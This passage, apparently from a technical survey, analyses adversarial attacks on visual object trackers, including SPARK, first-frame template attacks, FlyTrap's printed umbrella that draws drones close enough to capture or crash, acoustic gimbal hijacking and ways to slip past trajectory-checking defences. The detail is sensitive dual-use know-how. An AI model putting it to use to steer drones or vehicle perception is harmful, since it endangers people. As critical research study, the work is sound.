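Guo and colleagues turned both goals into losses that compare candidates' scores on the attacked frame. Let $b_0$ be the candidate that won on the clean frame, $y_0$ its score on the attacked frame, and $y_i$ the score of any other candidate $b_i$. The attacker lowers one of these quantities:

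$$f_{\text{untargeted}} = y_0 - \max_{\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,\,b_0)=0} y_i, \qquad f_{\text{targeted}} = y_0 - \max_{\mathrm{centre}(b_i)=p_t} y_i$$

A negative loss means that a desired candidate outscores the original winner, but a third candidate can still outscore both. The paper's claim that the attack reaches its goal exactly when the loss is negative is therefore too strong.

A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because far fewer candidate boxes satisfy its goal. For the 60-pixel object in the earlier examples, the score grid has 625 positions about 7.6 pixels apart. An untargeted attack can use any of the 400 positions where a box of the object's size does not overlap the object. A targeted attack can use only the 21 positions within 20 pixels of a given point on the grid, if it is held to the tolerance that Guo and colleagues allowed in their tests.

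A targeted attack also has less room for error, because it has to keep the box close enough to $p_t$ for the next point, $p_{t+1}$, to fall inside the next search region. An untargeted attack still succeeds if it moves the box farther from the object than intended, and the next frame becomes easier to attack.

In most attack papers, the goal is still the easier one of moving the tracker off the target without specifying where it should go. Liang and colleagues describe this traditional objective as the largest possible deviation from the true box.

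### How far the box can move in one frame

The cosine window makes large jumps expensive. Suppose an attacker wants a candidate at the chosen point, with raw score $c_a$ and window weight $\omega_a$, to beat a candidate at the centre of the search region with raw score $c_o$. With OpenMMLab's window setting of 0.42, and ignoring the weak size penalty, the attacker needs

$$c_a - c_o > \frac{0.42}{0.58}\,(1-\omega_a) \approx 0.72\,(1-\omega_a)$$

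The table applies this to the 60-pixel object, assuming the usual raised-cosine window and a move along one axis.

| Distance the box moves | Window weight at the destination | Score lead needed over the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 45 pixels | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 91 pixels | 0 | 0.72 |

Small steps need almost no extra score lead. The window moves with the box, so after several steps it starts to favor the false position. Once the box is 45 pixels from the object, the tracker returns to the object only if the object's raw score is 0.36 higher than the false position's. At 30 frames per second, ten steps of 10 pixels move the box 100 pixels in a third of a second, without a large change in the scores in any frame.

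The search region sets a firmer limit on the path's speed. The regression output can push a box somewhat beyond the outermost anchors, but the tracker cannot follow a path that moves much faster than 91 pixels per frame. This limit shrinks with the box, to about 76 pixels per frame if an attack cuts the box's width from 60 to 50 pixels.

### Why perturbations fade between frames

Guo and colleagues first tried to steer a SiamRPN tracker that used the small AlexNet as its feature network by computing a new attack for every frame. The basic iterative method (BIM) succeeded in 69.6% of frames, but it was too slow for live video because it needed ten gradient steps per frame.

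They then tested whether an attacker could compute fewer perturbations and reuse them. BIM's success fell to 17.8% when they attacked a random tenth of the frames and kept each perturbation until the next attack. They reported 53.7% when they refreshed the perturbation every ten frames. Random gaps are sometimes much longer than ten frames, which could explain part of the difference. The 53.7% figure is also doubtful, because ten steps every tenth frame average one step per frame, but the paper lists 4.6.

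A perturbation becomes less effective when the object turns or the background shifts, because its pattern fits one arrangement of pixels and no longer lines up with the features it was meant to change. In a targeted attack, an old perturbation also contains no information about where the path goes next.

Guo and colleagues removed some of these difficulties in a test on one video. They cropped every frame around the true object and aimed for a position at the top left of the scene. The reused perturbations still worked only on the frames the attacker had computed them for.

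### SPARK's accumulated increments

Like RTAA, SPARK starts each frame with the perturbation from the previous one. It then adds a small correction, called an increment. If $\epsilon_t$ is the increment for frame $t$ and $t_0$ is the frame where the current cycle began, the full perturbation is

$$E_t = \epsilon_t + \sum_{\tau=t_0}^{t-1}\epsilon_\tau$$

For each new frame, the attack proceeds as follows:

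1. It crops the search region around the box that the attacked tracker predicted in the previous frame.
2. If the frame number is a multiple of 30, it deletes all stored increments and takes ten gradient steps. On any other frame it keeps the stored increments and takes two steps.
3. It stores the new increment and adds the sum of all stored increments to the crop.
4. It runs the tracker on the altered crop and uses the resulting box to place the next crop.

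Each step changes the pixel values by 0.3 in the direction that lowers

$$f\left(x_t+\epsilon_t+\sum_{\tau=t_0}^{t-1}\epsilon_\tau\right)+\lambda\,\|\Gamma\|_{2,1}, \qquad \Gamma=[\epsilon_{t_0},\dots,\epsilon_t]$$

where $f$ is the untargeted or targeted loss and $\lambda$ is 0.00001. The $L_{2,1}$ norm divides the entries of $\Gamma$ into groups, takes the Euclidean length of each group and adds up the lengths. A penalty on this sum tends to set whole groups to zero, whereas a penalty on squared values would shrink all entries a little. Guo and colleagues reported that the increments became sparse in both space and time, so later frames in a cycle needed few new changes.

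The schedule uses 68 steps over a full cycle, an average of 2.27 per frame, compared with ten per frame for the frame-by-frame attack. In one example, the first frame of an attack took about seven steps to converge and each following frame took two.

The reset every 30 frames keeps old increments from accumulating. If all 68 steps pushed a pixel value in the same direction, the value would change by 20.4 levels. Guo and colleagues measured an average change of under 2 levels, so most of the steps must have cancelled each other out or left large parts of the image unchanged. Deleting the increments does not return the tracker to its object, because the next search region is still centred on the attacked box.

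Guo and colleagues had the attack keep more past increments, going from 5 to 30, and targeted success rose with each increase. The average change to the image also rose, but by a smaller amount each time.

### How well SPARK steers Siamese trackers

Guo and colleagues tested SPARK on three versions of SiamRPN++ that differ in their feature network. For the untargeted attack, they measured the drop in the tracker's precision at 20 pixels, in percentage points. For the targeted attack, they measured the share of frames in which the box's centre lay within 20 pixels of the chosen point. They built each path from random steps of 1 to 10 pixels per frame. The table compares SPARK with BIM on OTB100, where both ran ten steps every 30th frame and two on each frame in between.

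| Feature network | Precision without attack | Untargeted drop, SPARK | Untargeted drop, BIM | Targeted success, SPARK | Targeted success, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 85.3 | 78.9 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 38.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.4 | 54.1 | 37.8 | 51.4 | 30.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 29.8 | 27.0 | 23.8 | 17.1 |

On AlexNet, both methods make the tracker lose its object, but SPARK is nearly twice as good at steering it. BIM had reached 69.6% with ten steps on every frame, so SPARK's accumulated increments more than make up for its fewer steps. In the targeted test, SPARK also changed the input less, by an average of 1.36 levels compared with 2.14 for BIM.

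That advantage disappears on the deeper networks. On ResNet-50, SPARK's targeted attack changed the image by 1.70 levels and BIM's by 1.09, so some of SPARK's extra success may come from its larger perturbation. The ResNet-50 tracker still had a precision of 58% under SPARK's attack, so it was on its object in most frames.

The paper gives conflicting results for SPARK's targeted attack on the AlexNet tracker on OTB100. An opening comparison with frame-by-frame attacks lists 78.9% success with an average change of 1.04 levels. The main results list 74.6% and 1.36 levels, and give 78.9% and 1.04 levels as the untargeted results for the same tracker. A later test repeats 74.6%. Someone probably copied the untargeted figures into the opening comparison by mistake, but a plot of targeted success in the same paper has axes that reach only about 78% and 1.1 levels, which fits the 78.9% figure better.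 Guo and colleagues' ECCV 2020 version contains the same conflict.

ResNet-50's resistance depends on the dataset. On VOT2018, SPARK lowered the ResNet-50 tracker's precision from 72.8 to 18.5 and steered the tracker successfully in 39.5% of frames. Guo and colleagues used the same step size for all three networks, so they may have attacked the deeper ones too weakly. SPARK is also slower on the deeper networks. It processed 24.3 frames per second on AlexNet, close to ordinary video speed, but only 6.4 on ResNet-50.

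An attack can make a tracker lose its object without reliably steering it. Guo and colleagues also attacked SiamDW, another Siamese tracker. On one version, their untargeted attack cut precision from 81.7 to 7.5, but their targeted attack put the box near the chosen point in only 29.4% of frames.

Steering also depends more on what the attacker knows. In one test, Guo and colleagues withheld the template, so the attacker ran an object detector on the first frame and guessed that the tracker was following the object nearest the centre. In another test, they withheld the victim's predictions, so the attacker ran a separate copy of the tracker, perturbed that copy's search region and added the perturbation to the whole frame. The table shows the results for AlexNet.

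| Attacker's information | Untargeted drop | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Template and predictions | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| No template | 71.0 | 50.6 |
| No predictions from the victim | 67.7 | 46.2 |

The paper describes the untargeted losses as slight, but targeted success fell by about a third or more. In both tests the attacker still had the tracker's parameters. Without them, SPARK rarely steered the tracker to the chosen point, succeeding in 6.2% to 6.7% of frames when perturbations were computed on one feature network and applied to another.

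Even those few successes may be coincidence. The single-step FGSM had a targeted success rate between 7.7% and 7.9% on all three networks, although SPARK steers some of them much more easily than others. Some paths probably pass so close to the object that a tracker can meet the test while working normally. Guo and colleagues did not report a success rate for unattacked trackers, which would have settled the question.

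### Controlling size as well as position

SPARK's targeted loss ignores the size of the box. *Hijacking Tracker* (ICASSP 2020) describes an attack that controls both size and position. Its "shape hijacking" changes the shape of the predicted box, and its "position hijacking" gradually pushes it towards any position in the frame. An adaptive optimisation procedure combines the two to move the tracker slowly to a wrong target. The attack reduced the accuracy of leading trackers by more than 90% on OTB2015, but an untargeted attack could produce the same drop, so this figure does not measure how precisely the attacker controlled the box.

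Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking*, explained why the two have to go together. To move a tracker onto another object in the scene, an attacker has to make a candidate with the right position and shape win the comparison of scores. They trained a perturbation generator with eight output branches: four move the box left, right, up or down, and four make it narrower, wider, shorter or taller. Each branch has a loss that rewards one change and penalises all others. For a move to the left, with the clean box's values unprimed and the attacked box's values primed, the loss is in effect

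$$\max(c'_x-c_x+16,\,0)+|c'_y-c_y|+|w'-w|+|h'-h|$$

The first term stops falling once the box has moved 16 pixels, which caps the step per frame. (The paper prints a minimum instead of the maximum, but a minimum would not enforce the cap.) An attacker can then follow a path by choosing a branch for each frame, without computing gradients during the video. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (2021) instead controls position and size by moving a small fake target along a predefined path.

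The size of the tracker's box matters most when a machine acts on the box. Many drones that follow a person try to keep the person's box at a constant size, flying closer when it shrinks. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits this using an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern. The person being followed opens the umbrella towards the drone, and the pattern makes the tracker draw a small box inside the umbrella.

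The geometry determines where the drone stops. Let $d_0$ be its original distance, $\lambda$ the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and $r$ the size of the false box relative to the umbrella, all measured as lengths. The drone moves forward until the false box looks as large as the person did at first, which happens at

$$d=\lambda\, r\, d_0$$

If the umbrella is half as tall as the person and the false box is half as tall as the umbrella, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 3 metres. The pattern looks larger as the drone approaches, so a design that works at 12 metres may fail at 3. Xie and colleagues therefore optimised the pattern on simulated views from progressively shorter distances.

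Xie and colleagues tested printed umbrellas from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. A person carried the drone forward until the tracker's box regained its original size, which approximates a real flight. The progressive design brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, both for a SiamRPN tracker with ResNet-50 and for MixFormer, a transformer tracker. Patterns without that design never brought it that close. With them, the drone always ended within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but several trials had started within that range. Xie and colleagues also captured or crashed three commercial drones without access to the drones' trackers.

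The results for MixFormer are rare evidence of targeted control over a transformer tracker. In tests on recorded video, the progressive pattern succeeded 78.7% of the time against MixFormer and 50.8% against the ResNet-50 tracker, averaged over a range of thresholds for box size and confidence. However, controlling the size of a box inside an umbrella is easier than moving the box across the scene. Nourilenjan Nokabadi and colleagues ran only the untargeted version of SPARK on transformer trackers, so they did not measure how well it can steer them.

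### Switching to a chosen object

If an attacker cares only about which object the tracker ends up following, the path matters less, and the attacker can use an object that the tracker already scores as similar to the target.

Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, used sound, rather than direct changes to pixels, to make drones switch from tracking one person or vehicle to another. The sound disturbed the motion sensor in the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies the camera. The gimbal then turned the camera to compensate for movement that had not happened, which shifted the whole picture sideways. The attacker chose the rotation that would bring the tracker's predicted box closest to the false target.

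The method exploits the tracker's preference for nearby positions. Li and colleagues modelled SiamRPN as giving the same high confidence to candidates on both objects, so its choice depended mainly on which candidate was closer to the centre of the search region. A sideways shift can move the false target to the centre and the true one towards the edge. The two objects were usually only 1 to 3 metres apart because the gimbal's turning speed was limited.

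In simulations with five trackers, the attack made the tracker switch to the chosen object in 75.0% of trials and lose its target altogether in another 18.6%. The paper's headline success rate of 93.6% combines the two. Only the first figure measures targeted success, since an attacker who wants to take over a drone gains little if the drone stops tracking anyone. In its main form, the attack requires a sound source and a motion sensor hidden on the drone.

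Pixel attacks on newer trackers show a similar gap between losing the target and following something else. Gebremedhin and colleagues tested parts of their attack on SAM2 separately. Suppressing the target's mask alone produced a drift error of 2.8%, while the full attack, which also strengthens the mask over similar-looking objects, raised it to 10.8%. Even under the full attack, SAM2 more often wrongly reported that the target was absent (15.8%). Strengthening the mask over other objects therefore helps the attacker redirect the tracker, but gives only partial control.

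### What the 20-pixel test leaves out

SPARK's test of targeted success measures only the distance between the box's centre and the chosen point in each frame, so a box of any size can pass. For FlyTrap, Xie and colleagues required the box to be small enough, to lie entirely inside the umbrella and to have enough confidence for the drone to act on it. A box centred on the umbrella but as large as the person would pass SPARK's test without moving the drone.

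Like the precision score, the test is lenient for small objects, because the 20-pixel limit is more than the width of a 15-pixel object filmed from a drone. A box that lags two frames behind the path can still pass, because SPARK's paths move by at most 10 pixels per frame.

A success rate averaged over frames does not show how long the attacker held control without a break. A rate of 74.6% could mean one unbroken stretch covering three quarters of a video, or many short stretches with the box jumping away in between. Someone trying to crash a car needs the unbroken stretch. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) used a measure closer to that need. It counted an attack as successful if it moved an object's box into or out of a vehicle's path, or moved the box of a person under surveillance out of a camera's alarm area. The attacks projected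 patterns of light onto surfaces in the scene. In real-world tests they succeeded 80.8% to 89% of the time and took between 0.3 and 3 seconds on average. The patterns changed pixels by up to 5.86% on average, or about 15 levels out of 255, roughly ten times as much as SPARK's.

Guo and colleagues regarded their random paths as harder for the attacker than smooth ones because of their irregular shapes. But an irregular path is easier to recognise as false, since people and cars rarely change direction in every frame. Muller and colleagues made this criticism of the RTAA attack, which sets no final position and moves the box unrealistically. They argued that a Kalman filter could stop it. Such a filter predicts the next position from earlier motion and gives less weight to a measurement that disagrees with that prediction.

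An attacker who chooses the path can make it look natural to evade detection. Xie and colleagues tested this against PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether the last ten boxes look like those of a pedestrian. PercepGuard flagged 60.7% of inputs attacked with their plain pattern, but only 2.8% when they designed patterns that also kept the false box in a human-like shape. Against MixFormer, this constraint lowered the attack's success only from 78.7% to 76.8%. VOGUES, a defence that also checks body pose, still flagged 52.4% of inputs attacked with patterns designed to evade it, but it also flagged 66.3% of inputs with an ordinary umbrella.

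## Attacks that alter only the first frame

SPARK and RTAA change every frame for as long as the attack lasts. An attacker who corrupts a template that the tracker never replaces needs to change only one. In SiamFC, replacing the template $z$ with an altered version $z^*$ changes the score map for any later search region $x$ by

$$f(z^*,x)-f(z,x) = \left[\varphi(z^*)-\varphi(z)\right] * \varphi(x)$$

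The term in brackets stays the same for the rest of the video. The perturbation stays on the crop for which the attacker computed it, so it does not fade as a reused search-region perturbation does. The attack is difficult because one fixed error has to spoil the scores in frames the attacker may never have seen.

Newer trackers share this weakness. *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026) describes templates as central to both Siamese and transformer trackers. Some trackers, including STARK and MixFormer, update their templates from confident predictions, which may or may not remove a corrupted template.

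### The one-shot dual-attention attack

In *One-shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention* (CVPR 2020), Chen, Yan and colleagues attacked Siamese trackers by perturbing only the template. The attacker has access to the tracker's parameters, the first frame and the object's bounding box, and can change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The attacker tests the attack on the first frame by having the tracker compare the template with a search region cut from the same frame, twice the size of the template crop. The attacker ranks all candidates by score and looks for a template that makes the tracker choose a wrong one, even though the object looks exactly as it did when the user marked it.

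To fool an image classifier, it is enough to raise the second most likely label above the first. The same approach fails on a tracker because the second-best candidate is usually another anchor at or near the same position, and the regression output moves both anchors to almost the same box. The tracker would switch candidates and still follow the object. Promoting the most distant candidate has a different problem, since the cosine window lowers its score. Chen and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of the top 45 candidates and raised those ranked 90 to 135:

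$$L_1=\sum_{i=1}^{45} w_i\, f(z^*,x_i)\;-\sum_{i=90}^{135} f(z^*,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the candidate with rank $i$. The number 45 is nine grid positions times five anchors. If scores fell evenly with distance and all five anchors at a position scored alike, the top 45 would fill a 3 by 3 block around the object's centre. For a 60-pixel object, the promoted candidates would lie about 17 to 23 pixels from that centre, where the window weight is still at least 0.85. In practice, some promoted candidates are probably badly shaped anchors closer to the centre.

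The weight $w_i$, which Chen and colleagues call confidence attention, depends on the distance $d_i$ between a candidate and the top-ranked one:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{0.5+1.5\tanh(0.2\,d_i)}$$

It is 2 for the top candidate, 0.61 at a distance of 5, and never less than 0.5. The attack therefore acts most strongly on the candidates closest to the top one.

A second loss ignores the candidates and pushes the template's features away from their clean values:

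$$L_2=-\sum_{j}\left\|w'_j\left[\varphi_j(z^*)-\varphi_j(z)\right]\right\|_2, \qquad w'_j=\frac{1}{2-\tanh\left(20\,(m_j-m_{\min})\right)}$$

where $\varphi_j$ is feature channel $j$, $m_j$ is the channel's average value on the clean template and $m_{\min}$ is the lowest such average. This weighting, called feature attention, gives the least active channel a weight of 0.5 and strongly active channels a weight close to 1. A channel whose average is only 0.1 above the minimum already gets 0.97, so the weighting mainly discounts the quietest channels.

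The total loss is $\alpha L_1+L_2$, with $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.8 depending on the tracker. The attacker minimizes it with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes. The attack stops after 100 steps, or earlier if the top candidate is one that ranked below 45th with the clean template. Stopping at the first success in the rehearsal saves time, but a stronger perturbation within the same limit might work on more later frames.

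### How much damage one altered frame does

The table gives precision at 20 pixels. The random noise, like the attack, altered only the object in the first frame.

| Tracker | OTB100, clean | OTB100, random noise | OTB100, attack | LaSOT, clean | LaSOT, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 76.5 | 73.4 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 12.0 |
| SiamRPN | 87.6 | 83.1 | 27.8 | 42.4 | 10.8 |
| SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) | 91.4 | 85.0 | 33.7 | 50.2 | 12.2 |
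| SiamRPN++ (MobileNetV2) | 86.4 | 80.7 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 11.4 |
| SiamMask | 83.7 | 83.6 | 65.0 | 46.3 | 34.3 |

Random noise lowered scores by at most 6.4 points, so nearly all of the damage comes from the computed pattern. On GOT-10k, the average overlap of SiamRPN++ (ResNet-50) fell from 65.1 to 31.2. The paper lists the same scores under attack for SiamRPN, both for average overlap and for success at a threshold of 0.5, so someone may have copied one row into the other.

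The one-shot attack can be roughly compared with Yan and colleagues' cooling-shrinking attack because SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 had the same clean scores in both sets of tests. The one-shot attack cut the tracker's success score on OTB100 from 69.6 to 25.2, while cooling-shrinking cut it to 52.7 when applied to the template and 34.9 when applied to every search region. However, the one-shot attack has the advantage of optimising a new perturbation for each video, and the pixel limits differ. Attacks that change every frame can still do more damage at the 16-level limit. The generator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 reduced the same tracker's success score to 8.9.

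SiamMask, which has an extra branch that outlines the object pixel by pixel, lost much less precision than the other trackers. Chen and colleagues suggested that learning several tasks at once had made its features more robust, but this is a conjecture because they did not compare versions of SiamMask with and without the extra branch. They also called SiamFC fairly robust and attributed this to underfitting, meaning that it had not fully learned its training data. But on OTB100, only its success score supports the claim. SiamFC kept 56% of its success score under attack but only 35% of its precision, slightly less than the 37% that SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 kept.

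Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of the attack separately on SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The table shows the tracker's precision on OTB100; lower precision means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Without attention weights | With attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate scores ($L_1$) | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| Template features ($L_2$) | 38.7 | 34.3 |
| Both | 37.5 | 33.7 |

Either loss alone achieves most of the full attack's effect. With its attention weights, the feature loss comes within 0.6 points of the full attack, although it needs no search region or ranking of candidates. The paper averages scores over five runs but does not report the variation between them, so this small difference may be due to chance. For this tracker, then, choosing candidates carefully adds little to the effect of distorting the template's features.

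### Making an object unlike itself

*STA* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead changes the surface pattern of the object itself. The altered pattern appears in the first frame and all later ones, so both the template and the search region contain it. The attack must therefore stop the tracker from matching the altered object to a template that shows the same alteration, whereas an attack on a face-recognition system only has to make the altered face unlike the stored original.

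In SiamFC, this is hard for a mathematical reason. If the template and the matching patch of the search region are the same image, the score is the inner product of a set of features with itself, plus the constant $b$:

$$f = \|\varphi(z)\|^2 + b$$

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the attacker can lower the score only by weakening the features. Trackers with a region proposal network, such as DaSiamRPN, pass the two crops through different extra layers before comparing them. The score is then no longer a sum of squares and can fall much further.

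Wu and colleagues computed the pattern on a 3D model with a renderer that lets gradients flow from the image back to the surface. They minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[f\left(T(o;p),\,T(o;p)\right)+\lambda\,\|o-o_{\text{clean}}\|_2\right]$$

where $o$ is the surface pattern, $T(o;p)$ is the rendered and cropped image, and $p$ is a random choice of camera distance, angle, lighting and background colour. The second term limits the visible change. For DaSiamRPN, they replaced the similarity score with a loss that labels every anchor as background.

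They tested the patterns on 60-frame rendered videos of a car crossing a bridge and passing behind five columns. SiamFC and DaSiamRPN lost the altered car at the first column. SiamVGG, a version of SiamFC with a deeper feature network, recovered after every column. The average IoU fell from 83% to 17% for SiamFC, from 59% to 14% for DaSiamRPN and from 87% to 59% for SiamVGG. Random patterns changed these averages by less than 3 points.

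When Wu and colleagues moved the camera so that no column hid the car, SiamFC kept following it, but DaSiamRPN's score for the car fell from 0.99 to about 0.1 and it lost the car. This fits the mathematical argument, although the two trackers differ in more than symmetry. Wu and colleagues tested only simple rendered scenes, not real objects. The patterns were clearly visible, like camouflage paint, because the attack needed a very small $\lambda$ to work.

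### First-frame attacks on newer trackers

The strongest recent results are for the segmentation model SAM2. Gebremedhin and colleagues tested a version of DistractAttack that alters only the frame in which the user marks the object. They measured SAM2's performance by average IoU, giving it a full score when it correctly reported that the object was absent.

| Frames altered | Maximum change per value | Tracking quality |
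|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.836 |
| Every frame, with one fixed pattern | 8 levels | 0.420 |
| First frame only | 4 levels | 0.076 |
| First frame only | 8 levels | 0.069 |

The first-frame attack did far more damage with half the pixel limit. SAM2 wrongly reported the object as absent in 66% of the frames where it was visible, and followed something else in 9%. The attack therefore mostly stops SAM2 from detecting the object, and gives the attacker little control over what it tracks instead. Each test video lasted 100 frames (four seconds at 25 frames per second), so the results do not show whether SAM2 would recover later.

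Gebremedhin and colleagues attribute the damage to SAM2's memory, which carries the initial error forward. But the whole-video attack also alters the first frame, so memory alone does not explain why that attack is weaker. Its single pattern has to work on every frame, which limits its effect on the first. The attack may also be weaker because, as with STA, the stored frame and the current frame still resemble each other when both contain the same pattern. One could test this explanation by adding the first-frame perturbation to the later frames and checking whether quality recovers.

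In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded instead that the first frame matters little. They computed a perturbation on it, added the same perturbation to all later frames, and found that SAM2 still segmented well even at a perturbation limit of 32 levels. But they used DarkSAM, an attack designed for SAM2's still-image predecessor. When Gebremedhin and colleagues applied DarkSAM to the first frame only, tracking quality fell only to 0.803. When they adapted Zhou and colleagues' own SAM2 attack to the first frame, it fell to 0.245. The weak result therefore seems to be due more to the choice of attack than to the first frame being unimportant.

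A faint change to one frame made SAM2 fail, even though it outlines its object in every frame. This result also weakens the idea, which Chen and colleagues suggested for SiamMask, that learning to outline objects protects a tracker.

There is less evidence on transformer trackers that predict only a box. *Only Once Attack* (2023) describes a generator that perturbs just the initial template. The generator is trained with one loss that lowers the object's score and another that lowers the box's IoU. A targeted version pushes the tracker towards a false target that the attacker chooses. The perturbations reportedly work on transformer trackers without retraining. The largest drop across all the tests was 68.7%, but this figure is not specific to transformer trackers.

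### How realistic access to the first frame is

An attack on a live tracker has to happen after the user marks the object and before the tracker extracts the template's features. The one-shot attack may need 100 gradient steps. At the speed Guo and colleagues measured for BIM on a small SiamRPN tracker, that would take about three seconds, which a user might notice. A trained generator, such as the one for cooling-shrinking, avoids this delay. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) reports computing a pattern from the template in 8 milliseconds, although it adds the pattern to later frames.

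The attacker also gets only one chance. Chen and colleagues noted in 2021 that a first-frame attack cannot affect a tracker that is already running. If the user notices the failure and marks the object again in an unaltered frame, the tracker gets a clean template.

With recorded video, the attacker has plenty of time but must guess which object the user will mark and in which frame. Altering frame 1 achieves nothing if an analyst starts the tracker at frame 40. *DIMBA* (Yin, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) removed the need for the tracker's parameters by testing many altered first frames and keeping those that harmed tracking most. Each test runs the tracker through the video, so the attacker needs the later frames in advance.

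A physical version is even harder because a pattern painted on the object stays there after the first frame. The attacker then faces the same problem as in STA, making the object unlike itself. The one-shot perturbation works because it is absent from later frames, so an attacker would normally have to insert it digitally.

An attacker who can edit the template could replace it with a picture of something else, so a faint perturbation is worth the extra effort mainly when a person or a program checks the template before tracking starts.

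## Universal perturbations and generator networks

At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. SiamRPN++ takes about 13 milliseconds per frame (it runs at about 75 frames per second), which leaves about 20 milliseconds for an attack on the same processor. Most gradient attacks take longer. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the iterative C&W attack took 264 milliseconds per frame, and even the single-step FGSM was too slow. *Towards Adaptive Meta-Gradient Adversarial Examples for Visual Tracking* (2025) argues that methods like FGSM, which treat each frame separately, may disrupt tracking briefly but rarely for long.

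An attacker can avoid the delay by doing the slow computation before the video starts. One option is to train a perturbation generator and then run it on every frame, as in the cooling-shrinking attack and the Fast Attack Network (FAN) from *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2020). *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, by Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann, describes a generator that runs once per video and produces one pattern for all later frames. A universal perturbation needs no computation for a new video because the attacker adds the same stored pattern to every video.

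The table compares the computing time for a video of 590 frames, the average length in OTB100. Such a video lasts about 20 seconds, so a live attack's computing time has to be well below that.

| Method | Computation during the video | Total for 590 frames |
|---|---|---|
| BIM with ten gradient steps | 326 ms per frame | 192 s |
| SPARK | 41 to 62 ms per frame, depending on the test | 24 to 37 s |
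| FAN | 10 ms per frame | 5.9 s |
| Cooling-shrinking on search regions | 8 ms per frame | 4.7 s |
| *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* | 8 ms once | 0.008 s |
| Universal perturbation | addition of a stored pattern | close to 0 |

The laboratories used different graphics cards, so the small differences mean little. A generator can also slow a tracker by more than the generator's own running time. In *Universal, Transferable Adversarial Perturbations for Visual Object Trackers*, Nakka and Salzmann (2022) measured the speed of SiamCAR, an anchor-free Siamese tracker, while cooling-shrinking perturbed both its template and its search regions. The tracker slowed from 71.6 to 15.6 frames per second, which adds 50 milliseconds per frame, although the generator itself takes only 8. Their own universal pattern slowed the tracker by only about one frame per second.

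### The Fast Attack Network

FAN attacks SiamFC, which locates an object at the peak of a single score map. FAN trains its generator alongside a discriminator, which takes about three hours on one graphics card. A penalty on the distance between clean and altered images keeps the change small, but there is no fixed limit per pixel.

For untargeted attacks, the generator alters only the search region and learns from a "drift loss". Let $c$ be the highest score in the centre of the map, where the object should be, and $o$ the highest score elsewhere. If $D$ is the distance between these two peaks in grid cells, the loss consists of

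$$L_{\text{score}}=\ln(1+e^{-c})-\ln(1+e^{o}), \qquad L_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1}{\delta+D}-0.7$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The full drift loss is $L_{\text{dist}}+10\,L_{\text{score}}$.

The second part of $L_{\text{score}}$ rewards a higher peak away from the object. The first part, as printed, also rewards a higher peak on the object, which works against the attack. This matters little when the tracker is confident, because the gradient with respect to $c$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{c})$, which is below 0.02 at $c = 4$.

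The distance term favours small shifts. Moving the false peak from one cell away to two lowers the term by 0.5, while moving it from seven cells to eight lowers it by only 0.02. This suits the attack, which moves the box a little in each frame until the tracker loses the object. When Nakka and Salzmann rebuilt the distance term from the paper's description, it worked on trackers like SiamFC but not on those that predict a box by regression.

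On OTB2015, FAN lowered SiamFC's success score from 0.53 to 0.15 and its precision from 0.72 to 0.18. On VOT2018, failures rose from 48 to 246. The altered OTB2015 images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.93 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Liang, Wei and colleagues also tested FGSM and PGD, an iterative gradient method, but each reduced the tracker's scores by only 2% to 3%. These baselines are probably too weak, because they tried to relabel the best-matching region as background without raising the score of another position. Guo and colleagues' BIM attack used a loss that does both, and it lowered the precision of a SiamRPN tracker with a similar feature network by 72 points.

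For targeted attacks, FAN replaces the drift loss with an "embedded feature loss":

$$L_{\text{embed}}=\|\varphi(q+G(q))-\varphi(e)\|_2$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $\varphi$ is the tracker's feature network, $q$ is either the template or the area on the chosen path, and $e$ is a reference image in which noise replaces the object. Bringing both inputs close to the same features makes them match. Without this change to the template, the tracker would compare the real object with ordinary background, and its score would soon fall along the false path.

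The paper's summary reports a "drop rate" of at least 40% for the targeted attack. On OTB2015, this is the relative fall from the clean tracker's precision on the true path, 0.71, to the attacked tracker's precision on the false path, 0.42. The second figure means that the attacked box was near the chosen point in 42% of frames. The drop rate is easy to misread as a measure of success, but a targeted attack aims for high precision on the false path, so a larger drop means a weaker attack.

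Even this figure is weak evidence of steering. Liang, Wei and colleagues wanted a path opposite to the object's movement and defined its boxes as

$$b^{\text{false}}_t = 2b_{t-1}-b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the true box. The false box therefore differs from the true one by only twice the object's latest movement. If the object moves less than 10 pixels between frames, the false centre is less than 20 pixels from the true one, and a tracker that follows the object perfectly passes the test. The paper does not report how often the unattacked tracker passed.

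### One pattern for a whole video

In *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations*, the generator $G$ receives the template $z$ and produces one pattern, which the attacker adds to every later search region:

$$x'_t=x_t+G(z)\quad\text{for every } t$$

The template stays clean. Guo and colleagues found that reused perturbations soon stop working, but they computed each one for a single frame. Nakka and Salzmann instead trained the generator on search regions from many frames of each video, so it had to learn patterns that work despite changes in the scene.

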